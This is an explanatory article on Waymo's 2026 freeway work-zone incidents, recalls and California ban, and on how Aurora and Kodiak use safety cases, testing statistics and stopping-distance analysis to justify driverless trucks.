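During the December blackout, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions they could have crossed. But in 2026, its cars kept going on faster roads when the way ahead was closed. Between April and November, the company reported at least 24 cases of cars entering freeway work zones or closed lanes, and one of a car detecting floodwater and driving on. It filed three recalls over these faults, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

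### How a car finds its route

Navigation software stores the road network as a graph. Each junction is a node, and each stretch of road between two junctions is an edge with a direction and a weight, usually the expected travel time. The best route is the path with the lowest total weight. The classic algorithm, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, finds this path by repeatedly extending the partial route with the lowest total weight so far.

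Suppose a robotaxi can reach its destination by city streets or by freeway, and two ramps lead to the same point on the freeway:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to near ramp | 1 |
| Up the near ramp to the freeway | 1 |
| Start to far ramp | 4 |
| Up the far ramp to the freeway | 1 |
| Along the freeway to the exit | 6 |
| Exit to destination | 2 |
| Start to destination by city streets | 16 |

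The search runs as follows:

1. From the start, the program can reach the near ramp in 1 minute, the far ramp in 4 and the destination by city streets in 16.
2. It extends the quickest of these, the near ramp, and reaches the freeway after 2 minutes and the exit after 8.
3. The far ramp would reach the freeway after 5 minutes, so the program discards that option.
4. From the exit it reaches the destination after 10 minutes, which beats 16.

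Now suppose a road crew closes the near ramp. If the program receives a report of the closure, it deletes that edge, searches again and finds the 13-minute route by the far ramp. Otherwise it still returns the 10-minute route, and the car drives to the closed ramp. If the car detects the closure there, it can go back to the far ramp, which adds, say, 4 minutes and makes the trip 14 minutes. If it doesn't detect the signs, it drives up into the work zone and can't turn round, because freeway edges run only one way.

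Advance warning therefore saves just one minute if the car's own sensors are reliable. If the chance that the ramp is closed is p, trying it takes 10 + 4p minutes on average, so a planner that counts only minutes will choose it over the certain 13 minutes unless p is above 75%. But if the sensors miss one closure in 20, and the designers treat driving into a work zone as equivalent to a 1,000-minute delay, the planner should avoid the ramp once p exceeds about 6%. How much old or doubtful map data matters depends on how well the car copes when the data are wrong.

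A closure can reach the planner in three ways. The first is a map update from the company, which works well for scheduled roadworks but badly for anything sudden. If a crew closes a ramp from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. and the update reaches the cars two hours after the closure starts, the cars will treat the ramp as open for a quarter of the closure. If the company refreshes the map only once a day, the cars could miss the closure altogether or keep taking a detour after the ramp reopens.

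A live data feed is faster if someone enters the closure promptly and in the right place. California's emergency officials can declare zones off limits to companies through such a feed, but the California DMV created these zones for public safety incidents, not routine roadworks.

That leaves the car's own sensors, which have to catch whatever the map and the feed have missed.

### Loops, dead ends and wrong drop-offs

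Most routing failures are only a nuisance. In December 2024, a Waymo in Arizona kept circling a parking lot with a passenger who was trying to get to the airport, CBS News reported. Waymo said that the delay was about five minutes and that a software update had solved the problem. A loop like this can arise when the car fails to make a turn and the planner searches again from its new position. Because the graph has not changed, the best route leads back to the same turn. Adding a penalty to the turn after each failed attempt would break the loop.

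Self-driving cars can end up in a dead end because they obey a traffic restriction. In 2021, residents of a dead-end stretch of 15th Avenue in San Francisco told the TV station KPIX that Waymo's test cars kept arriving and turning round, up to 50 a day. The company replied that signs restricting through traffic on the next street left the cars no other legal way out. Each car may have taken a good route, but together they caused a problem because they all ran the same search and got the same result.

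A drop-off can go wrong when the planner converts an address to the nearest point on the graph. That point may be a few yards from the building but on the other side of a fence, so a good map also has to store where people can walk.

### Gates, chains and floodwater

A gate or chain can close a road that the map shows correctly. Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers in 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to NHTSA. Nobody was hurt. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. The company finished installing the main software fix in December 2024 and filed a recall covering 1,212 driving systems in May 2025.

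Waymo attributed the collisions to how the cars detected the barriers or how they responded to them. Better sensors solve only the detection problem. A car can easily miss a chain across a driveway because it is thin, but it can also detect the chain and brake too late.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable stretch of flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a road with a higher speed limit.

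Waymo doesn't explain why the software made cars slow down rather than stop. Slowing is sensible on most wet roads, since a car that stopped for every large puddle would often get hit from behind. But it is hard to judge the water's depth from its surface, and a car that drives into deep water can lose control.

As a first remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This amounts to deleting edges from the graph when heavy rain is likely. It protects passengers immediately, but it closes some roads that are probably fine and leaves the car no better at judging water. In a letter headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA accepted the filing but noted that the final remedy was missing and told Waymo to submit an amended report.

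### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Police1 reported that passengers could travel 45 miles on US 101 from central San Francisco to San Jose's airport. The cars had already driven on California freeways for years, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

The first entries that Waymo reported came five months later. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Road crews had planned these closures, as in the worked example. If the planner had had data on the closures, it could have routed the cars around them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations tracked and responded to closures.

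On May 18, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Better route data might not have helped, because the freeway was open and only some of its lanes were closed. The cars drove between the cones from the lane next to the closure. To prevent this with a map, the planner would need a graph of individual lanes that was accurate to the yard and to the minute, because crews move the cones through the night.

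Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the San Francisco area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" near where all the lanes seemed to merge. It then went through the cones and "sped up straight away", Slade said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car.

The acceleration is alarming, but it makes sense if the software had failed to recognise the closure. A closed lane is usually the emptiest one on the road, so a program designed to find a clear path at the speed limit can rank it as the best lane available.

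### Why cones are hard at 65 mph

The federal manual on traffic control devices advises crews to place cones along a closed lane no farther apart, in feet, than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph, that allows gaps of 130 feet, which is room for several cars. Human drivers treat a line of cones as a wall, but software that treats each cone as a separate object to avoid will find plenty of space between them.

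Waymo gave two causes for the entries, which were failing to recognise the work zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These can combine. A planner typically scores each possible path and takes the one with the lowest penalty. The following numbers are invented:

- Staying in lane behind traffic that is merging abruptly has a penalty of 50.
- Driving in a closed lane has a penalty of 200.
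- The software puts the chance that the next lane is closed at 20%, because it has made out only a few of the cones.

Moving over has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the car goes through the cones. If the software were 90% sure of the closure, the penalty would be 180 and the car would stay put. Raising the penalty for a closed lane from 200 to 300 would also keep it in place, since 0.2 × 300 = 60. But the car would then also brake or hold back for cones left on the shoulder, which is dangerous in fast traffic too.

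Blocked routes are harder to handle at higher speeds. With gentle braking (11.2 feet per second squared), a car needs about 60 feet to stop from 25 mph and 400 feet from 65 mph. If the software takes two seconds to interpret the scene before braking, those distances increase to about 130 and 600 feet. In a city, a car can usually stop and request remote assistance if its software can't determine how to proceed. On a freeway, it has probably passed the first cones before anyone responds, and stopping in a live lane is also hazardous.

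### The June fix

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again on May 19. On June 8, its Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work zones earlier and let remote staff do more if a car entered one.

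The company began the update on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. By November, Waymo had to stop again:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1–November 6 | Waymo's cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
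| November 10 | A Waymo tries to get past a highway patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 17 | The order becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway trips nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering its whole driverless fleet |

The counts and the November 9 date come from Rivers's summary of the recall documents. Some reports date the Burlingame and Interstate 280 incidents to November 5 and 6, but *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), a local report published on November 11, dates the Interstate 280 incident to Tuesday, November 10.

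Patrol cars ran a traffic break on Interstate 280, slowing and holding all the traffic behind them so that debris could be cleared from the road ahead. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and officers closed the gap. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

A map or closure feed could not have helped much here, because the closure was moving and lasted only a few minutes. There were no cones to recognise, so the car had to infer from the police's behaviour that an open stretch of road was off limits, much as it must when an officer directs traffic by hand at a junction.

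### Why it wasn't enough

The simplest explanation is that nearly every part of the June remedy depended on the car noticing the work zone. The greater priority for work zones, the lower speed and the extra remote help are separate measures, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will use none of them. Waymo's operational changes offered some independent protection at closures it knew about in advance, but at other closures the remedy depended entirely on the car recognizing the work zone.

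The remedy may also have been too narrow. The June recall concerned "construction zones", whereas the November one concerns closed freeway lanes in general, including those closed by a crash, debris or a police operation. Waymo had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the change may not have applied to a traffic break. But this can't be the full explanation, because the DMV described the Burlingame closure as active construction, which the June software was meant to handle.

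Waymo would have had trouble telling over the summer whether its fix had worked. The entries come in clusters, because a single closure can catch every car that passes. Of the 24 entries, 15 happened on just three days. It is therefore better to count bad days than bad cars. Between the public launch in November 2025 and May 18 there were three such days in about 26 weeks. If the fix had done nothing at all, the chance of no bad days in the 14 weeks from June 25 to October 1 would have been e^(−14 × 3/26), or about 20%. A quiet summer was encouraging, but it was weak evidence. (The sum ignores the growth of the fleet and the spring restrictions, and it assumes that there really were no entries before October.)

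Waymo reported nearly as many entries after the June software fix as before it: 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These counts aren't rates, since the periods begin and end with incidents and the company has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in each. The fleet was larger in the autumn and may have passed many more closures. Still, an autumn count this close to the spring's would be surprising if the fix had removed most of the risk.

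A company could also reduce these clusters without improving its cars' perception. When the first car enters a closure, the company could block that stretch for the rest of the fleet until someone has checked it. Three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame, so at least one followed another into it. A fleet-wide block would have helped if a person or program had recognised the first mistake in time.

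Waymo was slower to act in the autumn than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered work zones. In November, after eight entries in five weeks, it was still running freeway service when three more followed, and the DMV acted before the company did. Waymo may not have identified all eight as they happened, and eight scattered entries are less noticeable than seven in a day.

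### California's order and the way back

The DMV found that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. It noted that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May entries, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. The order removes freeways from an operational design domain that the DMV had approved less than a year earlier.

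Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other markets where it offered them, although the order did not apply there. It said it wanted to evaluate its performance. Its taxis kept running on surface streets, and it continued testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its driverless system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. As of November 30, the company was still working on a remedy for recall 26E086. In the meantime it was keeping driverless cars off freeways, the same approach it took with flooded roads.

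If "reliably" means, for example, that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Supervised testing can supply the encounters, but if the car seems to be heading for the cones, the specialist will take over before it reaches them. Waymo would then have to replay the scene in simulation to find out what the car would have done, and the DMV would have to decide how far to trust the simulation.

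### Are freeways the easy part?

On an ordinary day, freeway driving is much more predictable than city driving. Everyone travels in the same direction, there are no junctions or parked vans, and pedestrians are rare. A car can cover thousands of miles without meeting anything its designers didn't plan for. The November ban and the 24 entries don't contradict this. Most of the entries probably followed miles of uneventful driving.

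A work zone removes much of a freeway's regularity. The painted lines may contradict the cones, the map may be wrong, and people may be standing a few feet from traffic with no kerb or parked cars in between. City streets have roadworks too, but cars approach them more slowly and have more time to respond. On a freeway, the software has to decide correctly sooner and with less information.

Waymo carried the public on city streets without a driver for five years before it offered them freeway rides, which suggests that it did not consider freeways easy. Freeways have fewer difficult situations per mile, but each one leaves less room for error. Waymo's crash benchmark leaves out freeway miles, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

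The company stresses that the closed-lane events in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, as Claims Journal reported, and it has called the episodes largely isolated. The lack of injuries deserves some weight. The cars may well have kept detecting workers and vehicles after entering the closed lanes, which would make the risk lower than the videos suggest. But no collisions in 11 entries is statistically compatible with a risk as high as 24% per entry. The DMV was right not to wait for better statistics, because a car might have hit a road worker in the meantime.

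## Aurora's driverless trucks and the safety case behind them

Aurora's trucks do most of their driving on highways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes. By the end of June 2026, the trucks had driven almost 440,000 miles on public roads without a human driver. That is about one six-hundredth of Waymo's total, and far too few miles for crash counts to show that the trucks are safe. Aurora instead relied on a safety case when it decided to remove the driver.

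### The trucks and their observers

Aurora started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, at first only by day and in clear weather. Aurora says its trucks had by then carried more than 10,000 loads over three million miles with a person supervising.

The driver's seat stayed empty for only a couple of weeks because Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the cab. Aurora said at the time that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the truck itself. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, maintained that the trucks didn't need an observer but respected Paccar's wishes, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. In July 2026 Paccar still had no plans to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora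 advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

Aurora got round this by buying tractors from another manufacturer, International, and having the engineering firm Roush fit them with its system. Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026) reports that Aurora launched these second-generation trucks on July 22, 2026, first running them between Dallas and Houston with nobody behind the wheel. At that time, Aurora had 10 driverless routes. It had reported 12 in May in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), but that count included both directions between Dallas and Oklahoma City, where a person still supervised.

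| Date | Driverless miles since launch | New by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 20,000 | Dallas–Houston, by day |
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 | Night driving |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | Fort Worth to El Paso |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | Dallas–Laredo, both directions |
| End of June 2026 | Nearly 440,000 | No new driverless route announced |

The 2025 totals come from Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* and *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (both 2025), and the January total comes from its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Aurora (2026) gave investors the latest figure on its July earnings call.

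Nearly all of these miles had an observer in the cab. Aurora counts them as driverless because its system does all the driving. But the observer is within reach of the brake and might still prevent a crash, so they are somewhat weaker evidence of safety than Waymo's rider-only miles.

Aurora also reports "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions", which excludes any collision Aurora attributes to something else. This figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's crash rates, which include crashes regardless of who caused them.

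### What 440,000 miles can show

Even if the trucks have had no serious crashes, their true rate could be as high as about 6.8 per million miles at the 95% confidence level. This limit comes from dividing 3 by the distance, 0.44 million miles, as in RAND's calculation for deaths.

Human truck drivers do far better than that. In 2022, roughly 36 large trucks were in injury crashes per 100 million miles, and 1.8 were in fatal crashes, according to federal figures.

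| Outcome | Human rate, per million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Crash-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 0.36 | 0.16 | 8.3 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.018 | 0.008 | 170 million |

Aurora's driverless trucks have covered 440,000 miles without an injury crash. An average human truck driver would have an 85% chance of doing the same.

Aurora says the trucks it runs for the carrier Werner are each on course to drive more than 225,000 miles a year. At that pace, 200 trucks would cover 8.3 million miles in about ten weeks and 170 million in just under four years. Aurora would probably need more miles than that, because the crash rates for human drivers cover all roads, and trucks crash less often per mile on interstates.

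The safety results from the older trucks also only partly apply to the new Internationals, which have a different tractor, a new computer and a longer-range lidar. At the end of July Aurora had 25 trucks running, and only a handful were Internationals. Nearly all the miles so far were driven with equipment that the company plans to replace.

Mileage can at least rule out a terrible system. A good system, with 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, would have a 96% chance of driving 440,000 miles without a serious crash. A terrible one, with 5 per million miles, would have an 11% chance, so a clean record is almost nine times as likely with the good system. But it is only 1.5 times as likely with the good system as with a mediocre one that has one serious crash per million miles. Aurora needs another kind of evidence to tell a good truck from a mediocre one.

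### Taking one claim down to its evidence

Safety cases are much older than driverless vehicles. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that its platform is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

Aurora published its safety case framework in 2021. It grew out of one that Uber's self-driving division released in 2019, the year after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Aurora later bought the division. The framework's top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently when everything works, it is fail-safe, the company keeps improving it, it copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

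The steps below go roughly from the fail-safe claim to the evidence for it. The last two are illustrations, because Aurora publishes its claims but not the evidence for them.

1. The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
2. They remain acceptably safe when a part fails.
3. The system detects each dangerous fault and responds before it causes harm.
4. If the main computer fails at 65 mph, a backup computer keeps the truck in its lane and brings it to a stop on the shoulder.
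5. On a test track, engineers cut the main computer's power on straights and curves, with full and empty trailers, and the truck stops within the required limits every time.

Each step needs its own justification. Step 4 supports step 3 only if it belongs to a list that covers every fault that matters. Step 5 supports step 4 only if the test track is similar enough to Interstate 45. The argument also depends on the assumption that one cause can't disable both computers, and a mistake about that could have very serious consequences.

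Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and the truck needs three minutes to reach a safe stop. If the failures are independent, the chance that the backup also fails in those three minutes is 0.05 hours / 10,000 hours, or five in a million, so the truck loses both computers about once in two billion hours. But if 1% of failures, such as a coolant leak or a bug in shared software, disable both at once, the truck loses both about once in a million hours, 2,000 times as often. In a fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 20 hours a day, this would happen more than once a year.

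Aurora calls a safety case "closed" when it judges that the evidence supports every claim in it, and it must repeat this process for each new truck model. Aurora (2025) required a closed case for the International trucks before running them without an observer. It met its own requirements for the truck and the hardware before the launch, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *Aurora Innovation launches next generation driverless trucks*.

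Adding a new route takes much less work. Aurora approved driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of starting supervised ones. That speed is reasonable if most of the safety case covers the truck and highway driving in general, because engineers then only have to check what is different about the new road, such as its junctions and the places where a truck can stop.

### Standards and outside assessors

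The main American standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which came out in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author. It lists topics a safety case has to cover and mistakes developers tend to make, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't include a driving test or set a pass mark.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim had stopped being true. If a company claims that its truck keeps a safe following distance, it might count how many times per 1,000 miles the truck gets too close. The company can then discover that the claim is false before a crash happens.

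ISO/TS 5083, an international technical specification from 2025, is closer to an engineering manual for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It covers how to set safety requirements, design a system to meet them, and check the result. American federal law does not require compliance with either document.

An independent assessor reads the argument and inspects the evidence, usually without repeating the tests. UL 4600 requires the assessor to be independent of the people who built the system, but the assessor can work for the same company. Outside assessors are useful because their promotion doesn't depend on the launch date. But the developer usually pays them, as Cruise paid the law firm that investigated it, so it matters whether they can publish an unfavourable finding.

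The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in 2020. People writing a safety case with it may use only a few kinds of argument step and must justify each one. They must also write down "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer them or record them as remaining doubts. For example, a defeater for step 4 would be that the two computers share a cooling pump.

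Assurance 2.0 also asks how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. One measure is the logarithm of this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

Suppose a sound backup computer passes a test 99% of the time and a faulty one passes half the time. A pass is then weak evidence that the computer is sound, because a sound computer is only about twice as likely to pass as a faulty one. If engineers design a harder test that a faulty computer passes 5% of the time, a sound one is about 20 times as likely to pass, so a pass is stronger evidence. Repeating the easy test doesn't help if a faulty computer passes it for the same reason every time.

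### Waymo's acceptance criteria

A developer has to define "acceptably safe" before it can argue that its vehicles are. Waymo aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* divides this risk into three layers of hazard: those from the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, those from its driving behaviour, and those from running the service, such as problems with passengers or stranded cars.

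In 2025 Waymo published 12 acceptance criteria for approving a new software release. They include predicted collision risk, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, and whether the car impedes its own or other people's progress. Each needs a measurement and a threshold. For example, a company could require the predicted crash rate at each severity level to be below the benchmark for human drivers.

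Separate criteria are a good idea because they prevent a low crash rate from making up for cars that block fire engines. But Waymo doesn't publish its thresholds, and the criteria can only be as good as the tests used to check them. The August 2025 software release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses had presumably gone through this kind of review.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation can supply rare, severe situations that road testing can't. In a 2021 study, Waymo's researchers used crash records to reconstruct the movements of everyone involved in 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo.

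In 52 simulations the Waymo replaced the vehicle that had set off the crash, and it avoided every crash. Avoiding many of them required only a driver who was sober and obeyed the speed limit and traffic lights, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In the other 39 simulations the Waymo had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes, made four less severe and made no difference in three. In each of those three, another vehicle hit it from behind.

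Waymo's follow-up study in 2022 compared its software with a harder standard, a model of a sober, attentive driver. Of 16 crashes in which the simulated driver had to respond, the model avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12. The difference is small, but hardly any real driver is as attentive as the model.

Aurora did a similar exercise with about 30 fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. It concluded that its system would have prevented all of them. Even if these were a random sample of fatal crashes, preventing 30 out of 30 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% at the 95% confidence level.

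A more serious weakness of these studies is that they begin with crashes that human drivers had. They can show that the software avoids human mistakes, but they can't reveal mistakes that people rarely make, like driving between the cones into an empty closed lane. The results also depend on how realistically the simulation represents the sensors and the other drivers. The developer runs the study, so it could tune its software to the crashes in the sample. A simple remedy would be to hold back some crashes and test the software on them once it is final.

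### Objections to safety cases

A team that sets out to argue that its truck is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases for years. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, after a recent safety case had missed the danger. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", which had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

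Defeaters and independent assessors exist largely to counter this bias. They help only if somebody has the time and authority to look for reasons not to launch. A company could instead pay a separate team for each serious flaw the team finds in the argument. That wouldn't remove the bias, but it would give some people an incentive to challenge the case for launching.

Outsiders also can't check an argument whose evidence is secret. Companies reply that the full safety case contains trade secrets, and that a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. These are fair reasons to withhold software designs and some test results, but much weaker reasons to withhold the acceptance thresholds, the list of unresolved doubts or the assessor's conclusion. A regulator can still read the confidential version, as California's now does when a company applies to deploy.

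A safety case cannot cover a hazard that nobody has thought of, but a company can estimate how likely it is to encounter new ones. Suppose that test trucks meet 200 surprising situations, 60 of them of a type seen only once. A method developed by the statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next surprise will be of an entirely new type at about 60/200, or 30%. If that figure falls to 2% as testing continues, the list of hazards is becoming fairly complete for those roads. The estimate does not show how serious the remaining surprises will be, so the company still needs to monitor its trucks after launch and stop them quickly if something goes wrong.

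When separate programs handle detection, prediction and planning, a safety case can make a claim about each. But if a single neural network is trained to turn sensor data directly into a path, there may be no separate part that engineers can claim recognises traffic cones, for example.

Aurora uses an approach it calls Verifiable AI, which combines learned models with guardrails that enforce rules such as yielding to emergency vehicles. The company says this let it examine and validate the system's decisions, and was critical to closing the safety case in 2025. Guardrails work well for rules that software can state precisely, but a rule about emergency vehicles has no effect until the truck recognises one, so Aurora still has to test recognition statistically. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one emergency vehicle in 10,000, Aurora would need to test it on about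 30,000 varied examples without a miss.

The last objection concerns progress percentages. Kodiak, another American developer, ran 35 trucks with no one in the cab in the Permian Basin oil region in mid-2026 and planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. Its "Autonomy Readiness Measure" for highways is the share of claims and supporting evidence in the long-haul safety case that Kodiak itself considers materially complete. The measure rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

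A truck at 93% on this measure may not be ready at all, because the missing 7% could include the claim that it can stop after a brake fault. Kodiak replies that it knows exactly what work remains and has scheduled it. That makes the measure useful for managing the project, though the schedule looks tight. Kodiak gained nine points in about six months, so at the same pace the last seven would take nearly five more months, until late January 2027. The remaining work is mostly final verification and validation, where a failed test can force engineers to redo work they had counted as finished. Aurora used a similar measure before its own launch, which it still postponed from the end of 2024 to April 2025.

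Even a measure of 100% would leave some doubt. If the top claim depends on 100 others, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. One false claim won't necessarily make a truck dangerous, because good designs have several layers of protection, but the claims that have no backup deserve the most effort.

### Stopping from 65 mph

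A truck travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, stops in a distance of:

d = vt + v² / 2a

At 65 mph, v is 95.3 feet per second. Federal rules require a typical loaded tractor to be able to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet, which implies a deceleration of about 15.5 feet per second squared. The reaction times and the other decelerations below are assumptions.

| Stop from 65 mph | Reaction time | Deceleration (ft/s²) | Distance |
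|---|---|---|---|
| Software, emergency stop, dry road | 1 second | 15.5 | 390 feet |
| Human driver, emergency stop, dry road | 2.5 seconds | 15.5 | 530 feet |
| Software, wet road | 1 second | 8 | 660 feet |
| Software, gentle stop | 1 second | 5 | 1,000 feet |

Aurora's earlier lidar reached about 1,480 feet, far enough for a truck to stop gently. The new one reaches a kilometre, or 3,280 feet, which a truck takes more than 34 seconds to cover at highway speed. Lidar's advantage over human drivers is probably greatest at night, when dipped headlights light only a few hundred feet of road and a driver at 65 mph may be unable to stop within that distance.

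Maximum range overstates useful range, though, because detecting an object is easier than identifying it. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.05 degrees apart, they are almost three feet apart at a kilometre, so they may hit a pedestrian once or miss altogether. At 650 feet they are seven inches apart, which gives a usable outline. The truck may therefore detect an object in the road long before it can distinguish a person from a strip of tyre.

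The lidar also can't detect objects hidden behind other vehicles. Suppose the truck is following a van by four seconds, or 380 feet, and the van swerves round a stalled car 100 feet ahead of it. The truck has about 480 feet to stop, which is enough on a dry road but about 180 feet too little on a wet one, whatever the lidar's range. The truck has to leave a longer gap in rain, change lanes in time, or detect from the movement of the traffic ahead that something is wrong.

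### Where the shoulder is too narrow

A truck that can't continue because of a fault has to find somewhere to stop. Interstates normally have a right shoulder at least 10 feet wide, and a truck is 8.5 feet wide, so it fits with at least 18 inches to spare. On a long bridge the shoulder may be only four feet wide, so the truck would stick 4.5 feet into the traffic lane. Roadworks may leave no shoulder at all.

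If the truck stops for 20 minutes in a lane that 1,000 vehicles an hour use, about 330 drivers have to notice it and slow down or move over. If one driver in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a high-speed crash is about 3%. A driverless truck also has nobody aboard to set out warning triangles.

Driving on slowly to a wider place is usually better, if the truck still can. Reaching a place two miles ahead at 45 mph takes two minutes and 40 seconds, so the backup system must be able to steer and monitor the road for several minutes, which is much harder than braking in a straight line. It also needs data on where the good stopping places are, and must choose among them according to the fault. A truck that has lost one of several cameras can probably reach the next exit, while one that is losing air pressure in its brakes may have only seconds to stop.

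A closed highway poses a similar problem even when nothing on the truck is broken. A 70-foot articulated truck can't turn around at the cones, and the detour may fall outside the roads and conditions it is designed to handle. In May 2026 Aurora said its next software release would let its trucks drive in heavier rain and through the "full spectrum" of complex construction on its highway routes. It was also preparing its network for real-time rerouting. A good test of these changes will be how the trucks respond to closures like the ones Waymo's cars drove into.

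### The streets between the depot and the highway

Truck developers chose highways because ordinary traffic there is predictable, and early driverless trucks carry freight between terminals near highways for the same reason. But few warehouses are directly beside an interstate. In Houston, Aurora's trucks drive seven miles of surface streets to and from the highway.

Turning a corner there is hard because a trailer's rear wheels don't follow the tractor. In a long, steady turn they cut inside the path of the trailer's coupling by:

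R − √(R² − L²)

Here R is the radius of the coupling's path and L is the distance from the coupling to the trailer's rear axles. With R = 50 feet and L = 40 feet, the rear wheels follow a path 20 feet further in. The offset is smaller at a 90-degree corner because the turn ends before the trailer reaches the full offset, but the truck still has to swing wide and may need part of another lane. Its driving system must then predict whether drivers in that lane will wait, and detect any cyclist moving up on the inside.

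These few miles can contain a large share of a trip's difficulty. Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, including seven on city streets. As an invented example, if hard situations for the software were 20 times as likely on a mile of city street as on a mile of highway, the seven street miles would count as 140 highway miles. They would produce more than a third of the hard situations in 3% of the distance.

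Aurora's trucks already run without anyone behind the wheel between a logistics site in Midland, Texas, and a sand mine in Monahans, mostly along Interstate 20. The company has also begun supervised tests at weigh stations and at truck stops, where staff refuel the truck and the system drives it in and out. Trucks move slowly at these sites, which makes stopping much easier. At 25 mph, a truck needs about 80 feet to stop on a dry road, roughly a fifth of the distance it needs at 65 mph.

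## Rules for driverless trucks in California and in Congress

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in April 2025. At the time, California didn't allow automated trucks of that size on its roads, even for testing with a person at the wheel. The state lifted its ban a year later, and the Teamsters union is suing to bring it back. A committee of the US House of Representatives has approved the first national rules for driverless trucks, which would require every manufacturer to produce a safety case.

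### Federal rules written for a human driver

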